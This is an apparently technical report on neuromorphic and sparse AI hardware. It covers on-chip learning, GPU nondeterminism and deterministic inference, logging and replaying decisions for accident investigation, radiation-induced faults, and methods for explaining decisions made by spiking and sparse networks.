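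The usual arguments for on-chip learning are that it keeps private data on the device, lets the device adapt immediately and works without a network. An ordinary processor that learns locally has the same advantages. Neuromorphic hardware can also use less energy per update when examples arrive one at a time. Kudithipudi and colleagues, who support the field, concede that conventional engineering could achieve the same optimisations, though they expect drawing on the brain to be a quicker route.

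### Which chips learn after installation

Most demonstrations on spiking hardware still only run networks that have already been trained, according to *Spiking Neural Networks in Imaging*. The table shows which chips can change their own weights.

| Chip | Status | Weights after installation |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi 2 | Research | Can learn by local rules |
| SpiNNaker 2 | Sold as part of larger systems | Can learn if its program includes a rule |
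| BrainScaleS-2 | Research | Can learn, often with an outside computer |
| BrainChip AKD1000 | On sale | Last layer can learn new classes |
| Memristor learning chips | Laboratory | Can learn in small networks |
| SynSense Speck | On sale | Fixed until someone loads new ones |
| IBM NorthPole | Research prototype | Fixed until someone loads new ones |
| Groq 3 LPU | On sale | Fixed until someone loads new ones |
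| Taalas HC1 | Early product | Permanent, apart from adapters |
| Phone processors and GPUs | On sale | Can learn, but usually run fixed weights |

Learning on the device depends on the software as well as the chip. SpiNNaker 2's standard package for spiking networks supports only connections with fixed weights, so Béna's group had to write its own programs for the cores.

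## Recording, copying and repeating what a chip did

An investigator can fully record what a digital chip with fixed weights did, read its weights and internal states, and replay the run exactly, however close the chip's memory is to its arithmetic circuits. Analogue circuits and on-chip learning make this harder, as does event-driven operation, but only on some chips. Ordinary GPUs are the obvious comparison, though their results are less repeatable than many people assume.

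### Why a GPU's answers vary

A chatbot that always picks the most likely token may still answer the same question differently on two occasions because of rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, and ends up with 100 again after the second addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits but have the same problem, because they split long sums into pieces and add the pieces separately.

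How a GPU splits a sum can depend on the other requests in the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may repeat exactly for a given batch, but users cannot control which batch their request joins. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Reasoning models gave diverging answers to practically every problem, usually within about the first 100 tokens. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), calculating with 32-bit numbers largely removes the variation, but 16-bit numbers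 are the norm because they take half the memory.

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a fix that makes a GPU add up each request's numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 runs then gave identical results, down to the last bit. Two widely used programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, soon offered similar modes.

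In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well these modes work. Each comparison ran the same text under two conditions, such as in different batches or with and without a stored cache. The two runs matched only if the scores for every possible next token agreed to the last bit. The table shows the total matches out of 784 comparisons per model, and the ranges cover two versions of the attention code.

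| Software | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Gemma 3, 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 784 | 209–447 |
| SGLang, standard | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 402–784 | 291–338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

A mode that repeats its results exactly with one model can therefore fail with another. Many of the mismatches would not change any words, since tiny differences matter only when two candidate words score almost equally. Vosti, the group's own program, matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It chooses its calculation routines in advance, and its developers used formal verification tools to prove that batching and caching cannot affect the result. It is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode but faster than vLLM's.

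The overhead of repeatability is also falling. Xin's group got batch-independent answers in 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing modes. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the overhead of its own routines as minimal in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In *LLM-42* (2026), the server generates text at full speed and then, only for requests that need an exact replay, checks the text and redoes any part that fails. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no equivalent remedy that anyone had evaluated for image generators.

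With the best of these methods, an investigator no longer needs a record of everyone else's requests, but still needs the prompt, the random seed and the weights, as well as the same software version, settings, and type and number of GPUs.

### Fixed schedules and asynchronous messages

Placing memory and compute together doesn't add to these difficulties, and some chips that do so have designs that avoid them. NorthPole and Groq's LPU follow fixed schedules, so they add the same numbers in the same order every time they run a given program. The host computer that supplies the weights and inputs can log them along with the outputs. An investigator can then inspect the log instead of the chip, provided someone has checked that the log matches the chip. If an LPU shares the work with GPUs, as in Nvidia's racks, the GPUs still need software that keeps each request's result from depending on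 the other requests in its batch.

Event-driven chips look less promising because their messages have no fixed order of arrival. For example, a spiking unit with a threshold of 1 and a state of 0.7 might receive inputs of +0.5 and −0.4. If the chip checked the threshold after every input, the order would determine whether the unit fired. The state would reach 1.2 and the unit would fire if +0.5 arrived first. If −0.4 arrived first, the state would fall to 0.3 and then rise to 0.8, so the unit would not fire.

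Loihi 2 avoids the problem by waiting between time steps, which Timcheck and colleagues call barrier synchronisation. The unit adds up all its inputs before it checks the threshold, so the total is 0.8 in either order. Loihi chips also calculate with whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order.

In *Brian2Loihi*, Michaelis, Lehr and colleagues (2021) compared the first Loihi chip with a program they wrote to imitate it on an ordinary computer. They ran the same network of 500 neurons on both for 100,000 time steps. They chose a network with chaotic activity, in which one extra spike would soon change the whole pattern, and every spike, voltage and input still matched. An investigator could therefore replay a decision from such a network without having the chip. The evidence for Loihi 2 is more limited, but *Bio-realistic Neural Network Implementation on Loihi 2 with Izhikevich Neurons*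 (2023) found that single neurons behaved consistently on the chip and in a whole-number simulation.

The original SpiNNaker machine can lose messages. *SpiNNTools* (Rowley, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues, 2018) describes how a router drops a packet when the network jams, so that traffic can move again. The software can retrieve the dropped packet and resend it, but the router can hold only one. If the router drops a second packet before the software has collected the first, the second is permanently lost, although the machine counts and reports the loss.

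Running in real time causes further losses, because a core that falls behind discards the spikes it had no time to process. In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), the output's statistics, such as firing rates, still agreed well with those of a reference simulator. That is good enough for neuroscience, but an investigator can't tell from a count of lost spikes whether one of them would have made the robot brake. A count of zero is more useful because it rules out this source of error.

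SynSense's Speck has no common time step. Replaying its decisions exactly might require the precise timing of every event inside the chip, which an input log would not contain.

### What a log costs

Suppose a chip has one million neurons that each fire 10 times a second, and each firing adds an 8-byte log entry recording which neuron fired and when. Suppose it also has 120 million one-byte weights, about the maximum number of connections Intel gives for one Loihi 2, and receives video from a small black-and-white camera.

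| What the log holds | Calculation | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every spike | 1 million × 10 per second × 8 bytes = 80 MB per second | 6.9 TB |
| Every video frame | 320 × 240 pixels × 30 per second × 1 byte = 2.3 MB per second | 199 GB |
| Weights, once an hour | 120 million × 1 byte × 24 | 2.9 GB |
| Neuron states, once an hour | 1 million × 4 bytes × 24 | 0.1 GB |

The spikes would fill a one-terabyte drive in three and a half hours. The other three items together would take about five days to fill it, and the robot could overwrite them sooner if nothing had gone wrong.

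Intel's software for the first Loihi chip lets users attach probes that report a neuron's spikes, voltage and input current, but probing affects the chip's performance, according to *Event-based attention and tracking on neuromorphic hardware* (2019). *Solving a steady-state PDE using spiking networks and neuromorphic hardware* (2020) found that continuous readout slowed the run dramatically. The workaround was to keep running totals in the voltages of neurons without a leak and read them only at the end.

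Loihi 2 also allows such readings. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) compared the chip's spikes and voltages, neuron by neuron, with a reference simulation of a worm's nervous system. For a robot that has to react in time, the built-in counters that Timcheck's group used may be more practical. They record how many weight operations, memory reads and neuron updates each core has performed. If a replay produces different counts, it did not reproduce the original run. Matching counts are only weak evidence that it did, because different spike patterns can cause the same amount of work.

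### Rebuilding a decision from inputs and snapshots

An exact replay makes the spike log unnecessary. If *s*(*t*) is everything stored on the chip at time step *t*, and *x*(*t*) is the input, then a digital chip computes

*s*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*s*(*t*), *x*(*t*))

with a fixed rule *F*. Suppose the robot saved a snapshot at 3:00 and hit the worker at 3:40. The investigator can load the snapshot, feed in 40 minutes of recorded input and recover every spike and every weight up to the accident.

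For this to work, the snapshot must include everything that influences the next step: the weights, the neurons' internal states and, for a learning chip, the traces that its learning rule uses and the state of any random-number generator. The input log must record the time step in which each item arrived. It must also include the rewards and correct answers that the chip learned from, since these change the weights too. *F* must be the same, so if the chip's program was updated between the accident and the investigation, the replay must use the old version.

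A missing snapshot of the neuron states is less serious if the network has been quiet. In the rules that Michaelis's group worked out for the first Loihi, the leak is rounded so that any leftover voltage shrinks by at least one unit per step. A neuron that receives no input for long enough therefore reaches exactly zero. Networks that keep themselves active through internal loops never reach this all-zero state.

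Stochastic rounding makes learning harder to replay. Loihi stores weights and traces as whole numbers, but its learning rules often produce fractions. The chip therefore rounds a trace of 2.3 down to 2 with 70% probability and up to 3 with 30% probability, so that the average is correct. Michaelis and colleagues did not know how the chip generates its random numbers, so their program could match the learning only on average. The chip itself rounds the same way each time if it starts from the same configuration. An investigator would need either another Loihi or the details of its random-number generator to replay the learning exactly.

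The differences between the chip and the program stayed small over 100,000 steps, but the test involved only one learning connection, which the group had deliberately made too weak to influence the neuron it fed. In a network where learned weights determine which neurons fire, and firing determines what the network learns, a small difference could grow.

The weights of a digital chip such as Loihi change constantly while it learns, but it is possible to recover them from hourly copies and an input log, provided someone has built in the logging. Kashif and colleagues write that on-chip updates are inherently difficult to record, freeze or reproduce, which is too sweeping for digital chips.

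### When the hardware is noisy

On an analogue chip, *F* includes noise that nobody can record in full. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018), in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, sent the same train of 20 spikes repeatedly to the same neuron on a prototype of BrainScaleS-2, without changing any settings. The neuron's voltage changed differently each time, and the number of output spikes varied. This noise was the chip's only source of new moves as it learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. A noise-free simulation of the same network never did better than chance.

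Repeated replays can still give a probability of failure. If the chip is run on the recorded pictures 1,000 times and fails to brake in 70 of the runs, its failure rate is about 7%, give or take 1.5 percentage points. That may be enough to judge whether the robot was fit for use. But the rate cannot show whether noise or something else caused this particular failure, and using it assumes that the chip still behaves as it did on the day of the failure. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) argues that the noise level is likely to change over a device's lifetime.

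An analogue chip's spikes cannot be regenerated from its inputs, so deleting them loses evidence. On a crossbar, a less demanding option is to log the output of the analogue-to-digital converters. An array with 512 columns produces 512 outputs at a time, so at one byte each the log is small compared with the amount of computation. Everything after the converters is digital, so an investigator could replay that part exactly from the log.

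*From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) reports that users of the first BrainScaleS system can directly record only an analogue neuron's voltage. They have to infer its other properties by running experiments and fitting a model to the results. On a phase-change or resistive array, reading a weight means measuring a conductance, so the value is noisy and has limited precision.

### Mortal computation

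In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton called ordinary software "immortal" because the same weights run equally well on any copy of the hardware. If a network has instead learned to use the quirks of its own circuits, its weights are useful only on that device, and he called its computation "mortal". In his words, quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), such a computation "dies with the hardware". *Mortal Computation* (2023) extends the idea to any system whose software is inseparable from the material that runs it, including living organisms.

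In the Pong experiment, the chip's weights were 6-bit digital numbers that its built-in processor could read without error, so copying them was easy. But their effect depended on the neurons, which differ slightly because of manufacturing, and learning had adjusted the weights to those differences. To imitate a move to another chip, Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues shuffled which neuron played which role. The share of positions in which the chip would catch the ball fell from 85% to 47%, then recovered to 81% after about 25 seconds of further learning. The learning method still worked after the shuffle, but the learned weights alone preserved only part of the skill. Calibrating the neurons individually, which was not done in this test, would presumably have made the drop smaller.

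Investigators can't copy a mortal network, so the manufacturer and the injured worker's lawyer can't each test one in their own laboratory. A crash that destroys the chip also destroys what the network had learned. If learning stays on during the tests, they alter the network under investigation.

Few chips are mortal in this full sense. An analogue chip that only runs a trained network got its weights from a file, and the file survives. An investigator can't copy the errors in that particular chip, but these matter mainly for decisions near a threshold. A digital chip that learns is not mortal, because another chip of the same type can run its weights. The problem arises in chips that combine analogue circuits with on-chip learning, as in the memristor experiments of the previous section. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, apply Hinton's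 term to analogue weights that engineers have to tune on each system and can't simply move to another device.

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the problem, mostly with accuracy in mind.

After an accident, an investigator could experiment on a software model of the individual chip without touching the original, but would have to show that the model matched the chip at the time of the accident. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) builds such a model from measurements of the device, covering both its fixed irregularities and its random noise. The fixed irregularities are worth measuring because *RACE-AIMC* (2026) points out that they stay the same from one calculation to the next in real chips.

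*RACE-AIMC* uses this knowledge to decide whether a chip is reliable enough for a particular input or should pass it to other hardware. If the other hardware is digital, the closest decisions would be the ones an investigator can replay exactly. So far the method has run only in simulation.

Engineers can also correct a network on each device after installing it. *Lock-in EP* (2026) describes the usual method as a lengthy retraining by backpropagation with the help of digital hardware, and proposes an algorithm that runs on the analogue hardware itself. Correction brings a chip's answers closer to those of the original network, but it also gives every robot in the fleet its own weights, so the developer's file no longer exactly matches the weights in any robot.

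Finally, a second chip can learn to imitate the first by training on its outputs, a method called distillation. The copy will match the original on inputs like those it trained on, but an accident is quite likely to involve a different kind of input.

### The weight-change ratio

Kashif and colleagues suggest a much smaller record for chips that learn. They write that many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule changes a weight. Counting the flags over some number of inferences gives

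weight-change ratio = changed weights / all weights

If 12,000 of 120 million weights changed, the ratio is 0.01%. Kashif's group takes a low, steady ratio as a sign that the model is mostly frozen, and a sudden jump as a sign of adaptation, changed surroundings or tampering. The device could publish the ratio in a log without revealing its weights, and an operator could restrict any device that exceeded a limit. The proposal does not include a test on a chip.

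The ratio takes almost no storage and would show whether the robot was learning when its weights were supposed to be fixed, but it reveals little about what the learning did. If every weight moved by the smallest possible step, the ratio would be 100%, though the robot might behave just as before. The single wrong prototype that a mislabelled box can leave on Loihi 2 can cause lasting errors, yet it fills only 1,280 of up to 384,000 weights, a ratio of 0.3%.

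Even if only 0.1% of the weights change each hour, learning could alter every weight in the network within six weeks. The hourly ratios would look the same if a few weights kept changing back and forth, but comparing each snapshot with the weights as installed would reveal the difference.

The flag also responds only to weight changes made by the learning rule. It misses changes caused by drift in a phase-change device or by a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. Above all, the number comes from the device under investigation, so a dishonest manufacturer or an intruder who controls the chip could make it report zero.

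For digital chips, a stronger check is to have an outside computer read back the weights and calculate a fingerprint, a short code that changes if even one bit does. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, and it detects changes caused by faults as well as by learning, but it doesn't show how large a change is. To gauge that, an auditor could run the same set of test pictures before and after the change and compare the chip's answers.

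### Faults that nobody notices

Hardware can change a network without any learning or tampering. Neutrons produced by cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit in memory, and aging circuits can also alter the network. If an 8-bit weight is 5, flipping its lowest bit changes it to 4, while flipping its highest changes it to −123.

Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos (2024), in *SpikeFI*, simulated almost 190,000 faults in two spiking networks, one for handwritten digits and one for hand gestures. Most did no harm. In the digit network, disabling any single neuron in the first two layers left accuracy unchanged at 97.8%. Faults in the output layer were more serious. If an output neuron fires all the time, the network always chooses that neuron's digit, and accuracy drops to about 10%. If an output neuron never fires, the network cannot recognise that digit, and accuracy falls by about 10 percentage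 points. Average accuracy over the ten digits would still be fairly high, but if the dead neuron stood for "person ahead" in the warehouse robot, the robot would not recognise people in its path and could injure someone.

In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) programmed ODIN, an open-source spiking processor that can learn, into a reconfigurable chip and put it in a neutron beam. With learning off, they compared copies of the weight memory from before and after, and found that 492 of 262,144 bits had flipped after about seven hours. Accuracy on handwritten digits stayed close to its initial 82%, partly because the network used only about 4% of the memory, so checking only the chip's answers would have missed nearly all of the damage.

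The beam was roughly a billion times as intense as natural radiation at sea level, where about 13 neutrons of comparable energy pass through a square centimetre every hour. At the natural rate, a chip with 120 megabytes of equally sensitive memory would have one bit flip about every seven months, and a fleet of 1,000 robots, each carrying one such chip, would have about five a day. Most would be harmless, and conventional chips have the same problem.

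Learning makes such faults harder to find. Nijsink and colleagues counted flipped bits only with learning off, because otherwise they could not have told damage from newly learned weights. Learning can also repair some of the damage. In simulations based on the measured error rate, networks that kept learning tended to hold their accuracy better over long periods than fixed ones. But in the beam, two of the six four-hour runs with learning on ended in a sudden, large loss of accuracy. The group suspects faults outside the weight memory, which its simulations did not cover. Storing three copies of every weight and taking the majority value can also correct flipped bits in the weights, but it tripled the memory from 36 to 108 kilobytes.

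A replay can distinguish damage from learning on a digital chip. If an undamaged chip starts from the last good snapshot, receives the same inputs and ends up with different weights from the original chip, something other than the learning rule must have changed the original's weights. For everyday monitoring, Spyrou and colleagues suggest a short set of test inputs, chosen to expose the critical faults, that a device can run whenever it is idle. The robot could run them while it charges, with learning switched off so that the test doesn't change the weights.

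## Explaining a decision made by a spiking or sparse network

An investigator with a complete log and an exact replay can list every spike in the warehouse robot's network and still not know why the robot failed to brake. Even for a single unit, several methods of deciding which spikes mattered give different answers.

The example unit from the section on spiking chips has a threshold of 1 and keeps 90% of its state from one step to the next. It received spikes from input A at step 1, input B at step 3 and input A again at step 4, when it fired. By then, the first spike's contribution had faded from 0.6 to 0.437 and the second's from 0.5 to 0.45.

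| Spike | Contribution at step 4 | Share of the total | Does the unit fire without it? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 | 0.437 | 29% | Yes | 1/6 |
| B, step 3 | 0.450 | 30% | Yes | 1/6 |
| A, step 4 | 0.600 | 40% | No | 2/3 |

The last column uses a method from game theory that adds the spikes in every possible order and counts how often each one pushes the unit over the threshold. Depending on the method, the final spike gets 40%, two thirds or all of the credit, even though the log is the same.

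### Are brain-like networks easier to read?

The argument that brain-like networks are explainable is that few units are active at once, each unit responds only to its neighbours, and the timing of spikes shows the order of events. However, Jung (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Spiking Neural Networks*, considers it nearly impossible for a person to trace a spiking network's prediction by hand, because many asynchronous interactions produce it.

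The Decoder's *A new language model design draws inspiration from the structure of the human brain* argues that only about 5% of the neurons in Dragon Hatchling, a language model from the company Pathway, are active at a time, which should make it easier to see what the model is working on. But 5% is still about 410 active neurons out of 8,192, or 50,000 out of a million, and each may stand for several unrelated things. Sparse activity is also not unique to brain-like networks. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a computation in an ordinary language model as sparsely with the model's own neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to break the model's activity down into simpler features.

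A unit in any neural network depends only on the units connected to it, so local interaction does not distinguish brain-like networks from others. The number of connections matters more for explaining a decision, because a person can fairly easily understand a unit with four inputs but not one with 4,000, even if it rarely fires. Event-driven chips save energy when units are silent, but a mostly silent network can still have millions of connections.

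Timing helps more, at least in simple networks. In the example unit, a spike loses half its influence in about seven steps and retains only 0.5% after 50, so an investigator can ignore input older than that. Feedback removes this limit, because activity can circulate in a loop long after the event that started it. The order of events also doesn't show what caused a decision, since many of the spikes before it are unrelated to it.

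Jung's objection is accurate, but it also applies to ordinary networks. Nobody traces billions of multiplications by hand, and software can trace spikes as easily as multiplications. It is difficult to reduce the trace to a short explanation that is still true.

### Tracing a decision back to the input

A common way to explain an ordinary image network's decision is to measure how much the winning answer's score would change if one pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation computes this number, the gradient, for every pixel at once. *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* (Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch, 2023) adapts this method to spiking networks. It uses the winning output neuron's spike count as the score and treats the jump at the firing threshold as a gentle slope so that gradients can be computed, as engineers do in training. The result is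 a value for every pixel at every time step, which estimates how much an extra or missing spike there would matter. Adding up each pixel's values over time gives a single map of the image, like those made for ordinary networks.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. A second version, integrated gradients, therefore goes from a black picture to the real one in 50 steps and combines the gradients from each step. Recordings from an event camera cannot be dimmed like a picture, so the group started from an empty recording and gradually added the time steps of the real one.

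Two tests checked whether the maps were faithful to the network. One measured how quickly accuracy fell when the pixels or spikes that the maps rated most important were removed first. The other started from a blank input and restored the most important ones first. One network recognised small greyscale pictures from CIFAR-10 with 63% accuracy, and the other recognised hand gestures filmed with an event camera with 81.4% accuracy. On 600 pictures that the first network had classified correctly, restoring about 5% of the spikes, chosen by integrated gradients, was enough for it to get about half of them right again.

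The most useful result for an investigator with a spike log is that high activity was not a reliable guide to which spikes mattered. Bitar and colleagues also tested activity maps, which show where units in a given layer fired most. When they removed or restored the spikes of encoded pictures, following these maps worked worse than choosing spikes at random. Inverted maps, which ranked the quietest regions as most important, worked better than random. The group suspects that much of the activity was suppressing other activity. On the gesture recordings, however, the original maps beat the inverted ones. An investigator who simply looked for the busiest part of the robot's network might therefore be looking in the wrong place, and would have no rule for telling when that was so.

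The gradient methods had weaknesses too. When the group removed or restored whole pixels, RISE and LIME, two slower methods that treat the network as a black box, did at least as well. They took 13 and 50 seconds per picture, compared with 1.5 seconds for integrated gradients and 0.03 seconds for simple gradients. The results also depended on whether the group replaced missing pixels with black, grey or white, because a picture with many pixels replaced is unlike anything the network saw in training. For the gestures, removing fewer than 5% of the possible spike positions was enough to overturn the original answer, but an event camera leaves most positions empty, so those removed may have held a large share of the recorded spikes.

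The method used to convert a picture into spikes also affects the explanation of the network's decision. Bitar and colleagues converted the same pictures using four methods and got very different explanation maps. When each pixel produced one spike, timed by its brightness, the map showed clear clusters, while two of the other methods produced maps that looked like noise. A clear map is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

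### Explaining a simpler copy

Jung copies a trained spiking network's weights into an ordinary network without spikes and explains the copy. Standard explanation tools work on the copy without modification. Jung uses SHAP, which estimates each input's Shapley value, the measure in the last column of the table above.

The copy detected malicious activity in network traffic records with up to 87% accuracy and relied on features similar to those used by an ordinary network trained from scratch. In a second study, Jung modelled individuals' depression levels and found that the most influential factors were mainly anxiety and diet, in line with earlier findings. Jung acknowledges that the data were scarce and unbalanced.

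Agreement with earlier findings makes an explanation plausible, but it does not establish that the spiking network used those factors. Establishing that requires the copy to behave like the original. Jung found that the two networks' predictions largely overlapped, but they could still reach the same answers for different reasons. A copy without spikes also has trouble with timing. If input A sends the example unit spikes at steps 1 and 2, the total reaches 1.14 and the unit fires. If the spikes come at steps 1 and 8, the total is only 0.89 and the unit stays silent. A copy that receives only the number of spikes cannot distinguish these cases. This may not matter for a table of traffic statistics, but it could for a robot detecting a person stepping into its path.

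### Weights that record probabilities

Another option is to use a network whose weights already mean something. In a Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network (BCPNN), each weight records how much more often two units are active together than they would be by chance:

*w* = log(*p*(both) / (*p*(first) × *p*(second)))

A positive weight means two units are active together more often than chance would predict, zero means they are independent, and a negative weight means they are active together less often. Each unit also has a bias, the logarithm of how often it is active. Each group of units represents an attribute, such as colour or size, and the units within it compete so that their outputs add up to 1.

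Suppose the robot's camera saw a yellow jacket in 30% of training frames, a person was ahead in 20%, and both were true in 15%. If the two were independent, both would be true in only 6% of frames, so the weight is log(0.15/0.06), or 0.92. Adding the bias, log 0.2 or −1.61, gives −0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. This is correct, since half the frames with a yellow jacket also had a person ahead. An investigator could read from the sum that the jacket counted in favour of braking, and by how much.

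Makridis, Fatouros and colleagues argue in *Native Explainability for Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Networks* (2026) that these networks (BCPNNs) are transparent by design. They list 16 kinds of explanation that a BCPNN can provide from numbers it already holds, including each input's contribution, the margin between the winner and the runner-up, and a reconstruction of the expected input. They add five more based on the network's settings. In a spiking version, for example, one time constant shows how far back the evidence goes.

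The claim that the outputs are calibrated by construction is too strong, because the formula treats every input as independent evidence. If the robot had a second camera that saw the same jacket, the network would count the jacket twice, and its confidence that a person was ahead would rise from 50% to 80%. The explanation would correctly report both contributions, but the probability would be wrong. Explanations also get harder to read with several layers, because a unit in a middle layer may represent a combination of attributes that has no name.

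Makridis and colleagues have not yet tested this proposal experimentally. The numbers in their example of a financial decision are illustrative, and they say they still have to measure faithfulness, compare the newer explanations with standard methods and test them on users. Bitar's group measured faithfulness, but only on small tasks, and produced its maps on a PC with a GPU. None of these methods has yet generated its explanations on a neuromorphic chip.

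### Networks with very few connections

The best evidence that sparse networks are easier to understand comes from language models that do not spike. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models to write Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron in these models therefore takes input from only a handful of channels instead of the usual thousands.

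They then looked for the part of the model, or circuit, responsible for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. They gave every neuron and channel an on/off switch and held anything switched off at its average value. The group trained the switches to keep as few parts as possible while the model still gave the right answer a typical probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. As a check, the group removed only the circuit from the full model, which then did badly on the task.

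The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An investigator needs explanations like this one, which predicted a failure that nobody had seen. The work took about one researcher-day per circuit, and the group doubts that it could have traced the bracket circuit without already knowing which task to look at.

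#### Small circuits can mislead

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but some of the circuits did not match what the full model was doing.

In one test, Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 parts for a sensible pronoun task. Switching off enough of a large network can build a mechanism that the network never used.

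In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using examples that paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite gender to the second name. Many circuits did this, and they were nearly always wrong when both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time in those cases, so it must have used a different method.

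Drori's results concern the search for circuits, and Drori does not conclude that sparse training is a bad idea. The results also do not show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong, because Drori set missing parts to zero instead of their average values, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Gao's group concedes that its circuits fail stricter tests, in which every supposedly irrelevant part should be free to take any value it normally has. The practical lesson for an accident investigator is to test an explanation on new inputs before believing it.

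#### Reading single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, without starting from a task, and noted where the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered only at the words "import" and "from". A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

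| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse weights are therefore much easier to describe, though most still have no reliable rule. The rules also show only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases, and most depend on a single word or symbol. The method could not produce a rule like "this weight matters when the sentence is about a person".

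### Could chips that skip zeros make them affordable?

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by one of the researchers behind the work, calls this "a terrible cost". GPU design is a large part of the reason. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second in its matrix units, which work on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other circuits, which can skip scattered zeros. Counting arithmetic alone, these other circuits should be faster when fewer than about 6% of the weights are non-zero, but the group found that they were faster only below 1%.

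Neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2 store connections individually and process only those that a message reaches, which seems ideal for these models. Gao and colleagues did not test such a chip, so the following estimate is inferred from separate results.

If a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one, but only one in 1,000 of its weights is non-zero, a chip that skipped every zero would do 10% to 100% of the dense model's arithmetic. It would also need less memory for the weights. A dense matrix of 2,048 by 8,192 weights takes up 16.8 megabytes at 8 bits per weight. With only one weight in 1,000 left, the values and their positions would take up about 50 kilobytes, which would fit in the 192 kilobytes of a single Loihi 2 core. Gao's group has not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and Intel says one Loihi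 2 chip can hold up to 120 million.

The saving would be smaller in practice, because looking up and delivering scattered values takes more energy than streaming them in order. Deleting weights also helped little in the image networks that Yik and colleagues tested, though it worked better in fully connected layers, which make up most of a language model.

Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could never fit in as much computation as one designed for dense blocks, because wires that can connect any weight to any arithmetic circuit take up space. This limit matters most for training and for large batches. A device that serves one user at a time spends much of its time waiting for weights, so it might lose less from having fewer arithmetic circuits and gain more from fetching less data.

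Training would still be expensive even if inference became cheaper. The OpenAI method starts with a dense model and gradually removes weights over the first half of training. Throughout training, it calculates an update for every weight, including those that are zero, since any of them might be needed later. A developer would pay for training only once per model and could then install the model in many robots. But the models built this way so far are small, and Gao and colleagues think more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

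Sparse models may also offer some of this benefit without being deployed. Gao's group trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. When the researchers changed the signal for quotation marks in the sparse model and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to use the other kind of mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. If the method scales, an investigator could study a sparse counterpart on a GPU while the robot ran the efficient dense network.

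### Dragon Hatchling

Pathway designed its language model to resemble a brain more closely. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe a network of neurons with fixed weights from training and a second set of connection strengths that change as the model reads. If neuron *i* is active with strength *Y* and neuron *j* then becomes active with strength *X*, the connection between them grows by

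Δ*σ* = *YX*

These strengths serve as the model's short-term memory, in place of a growing list of past tokens. The team reports that models with 10 million to 1 billion weights performed about as well on language and translation as same-sized models built like GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

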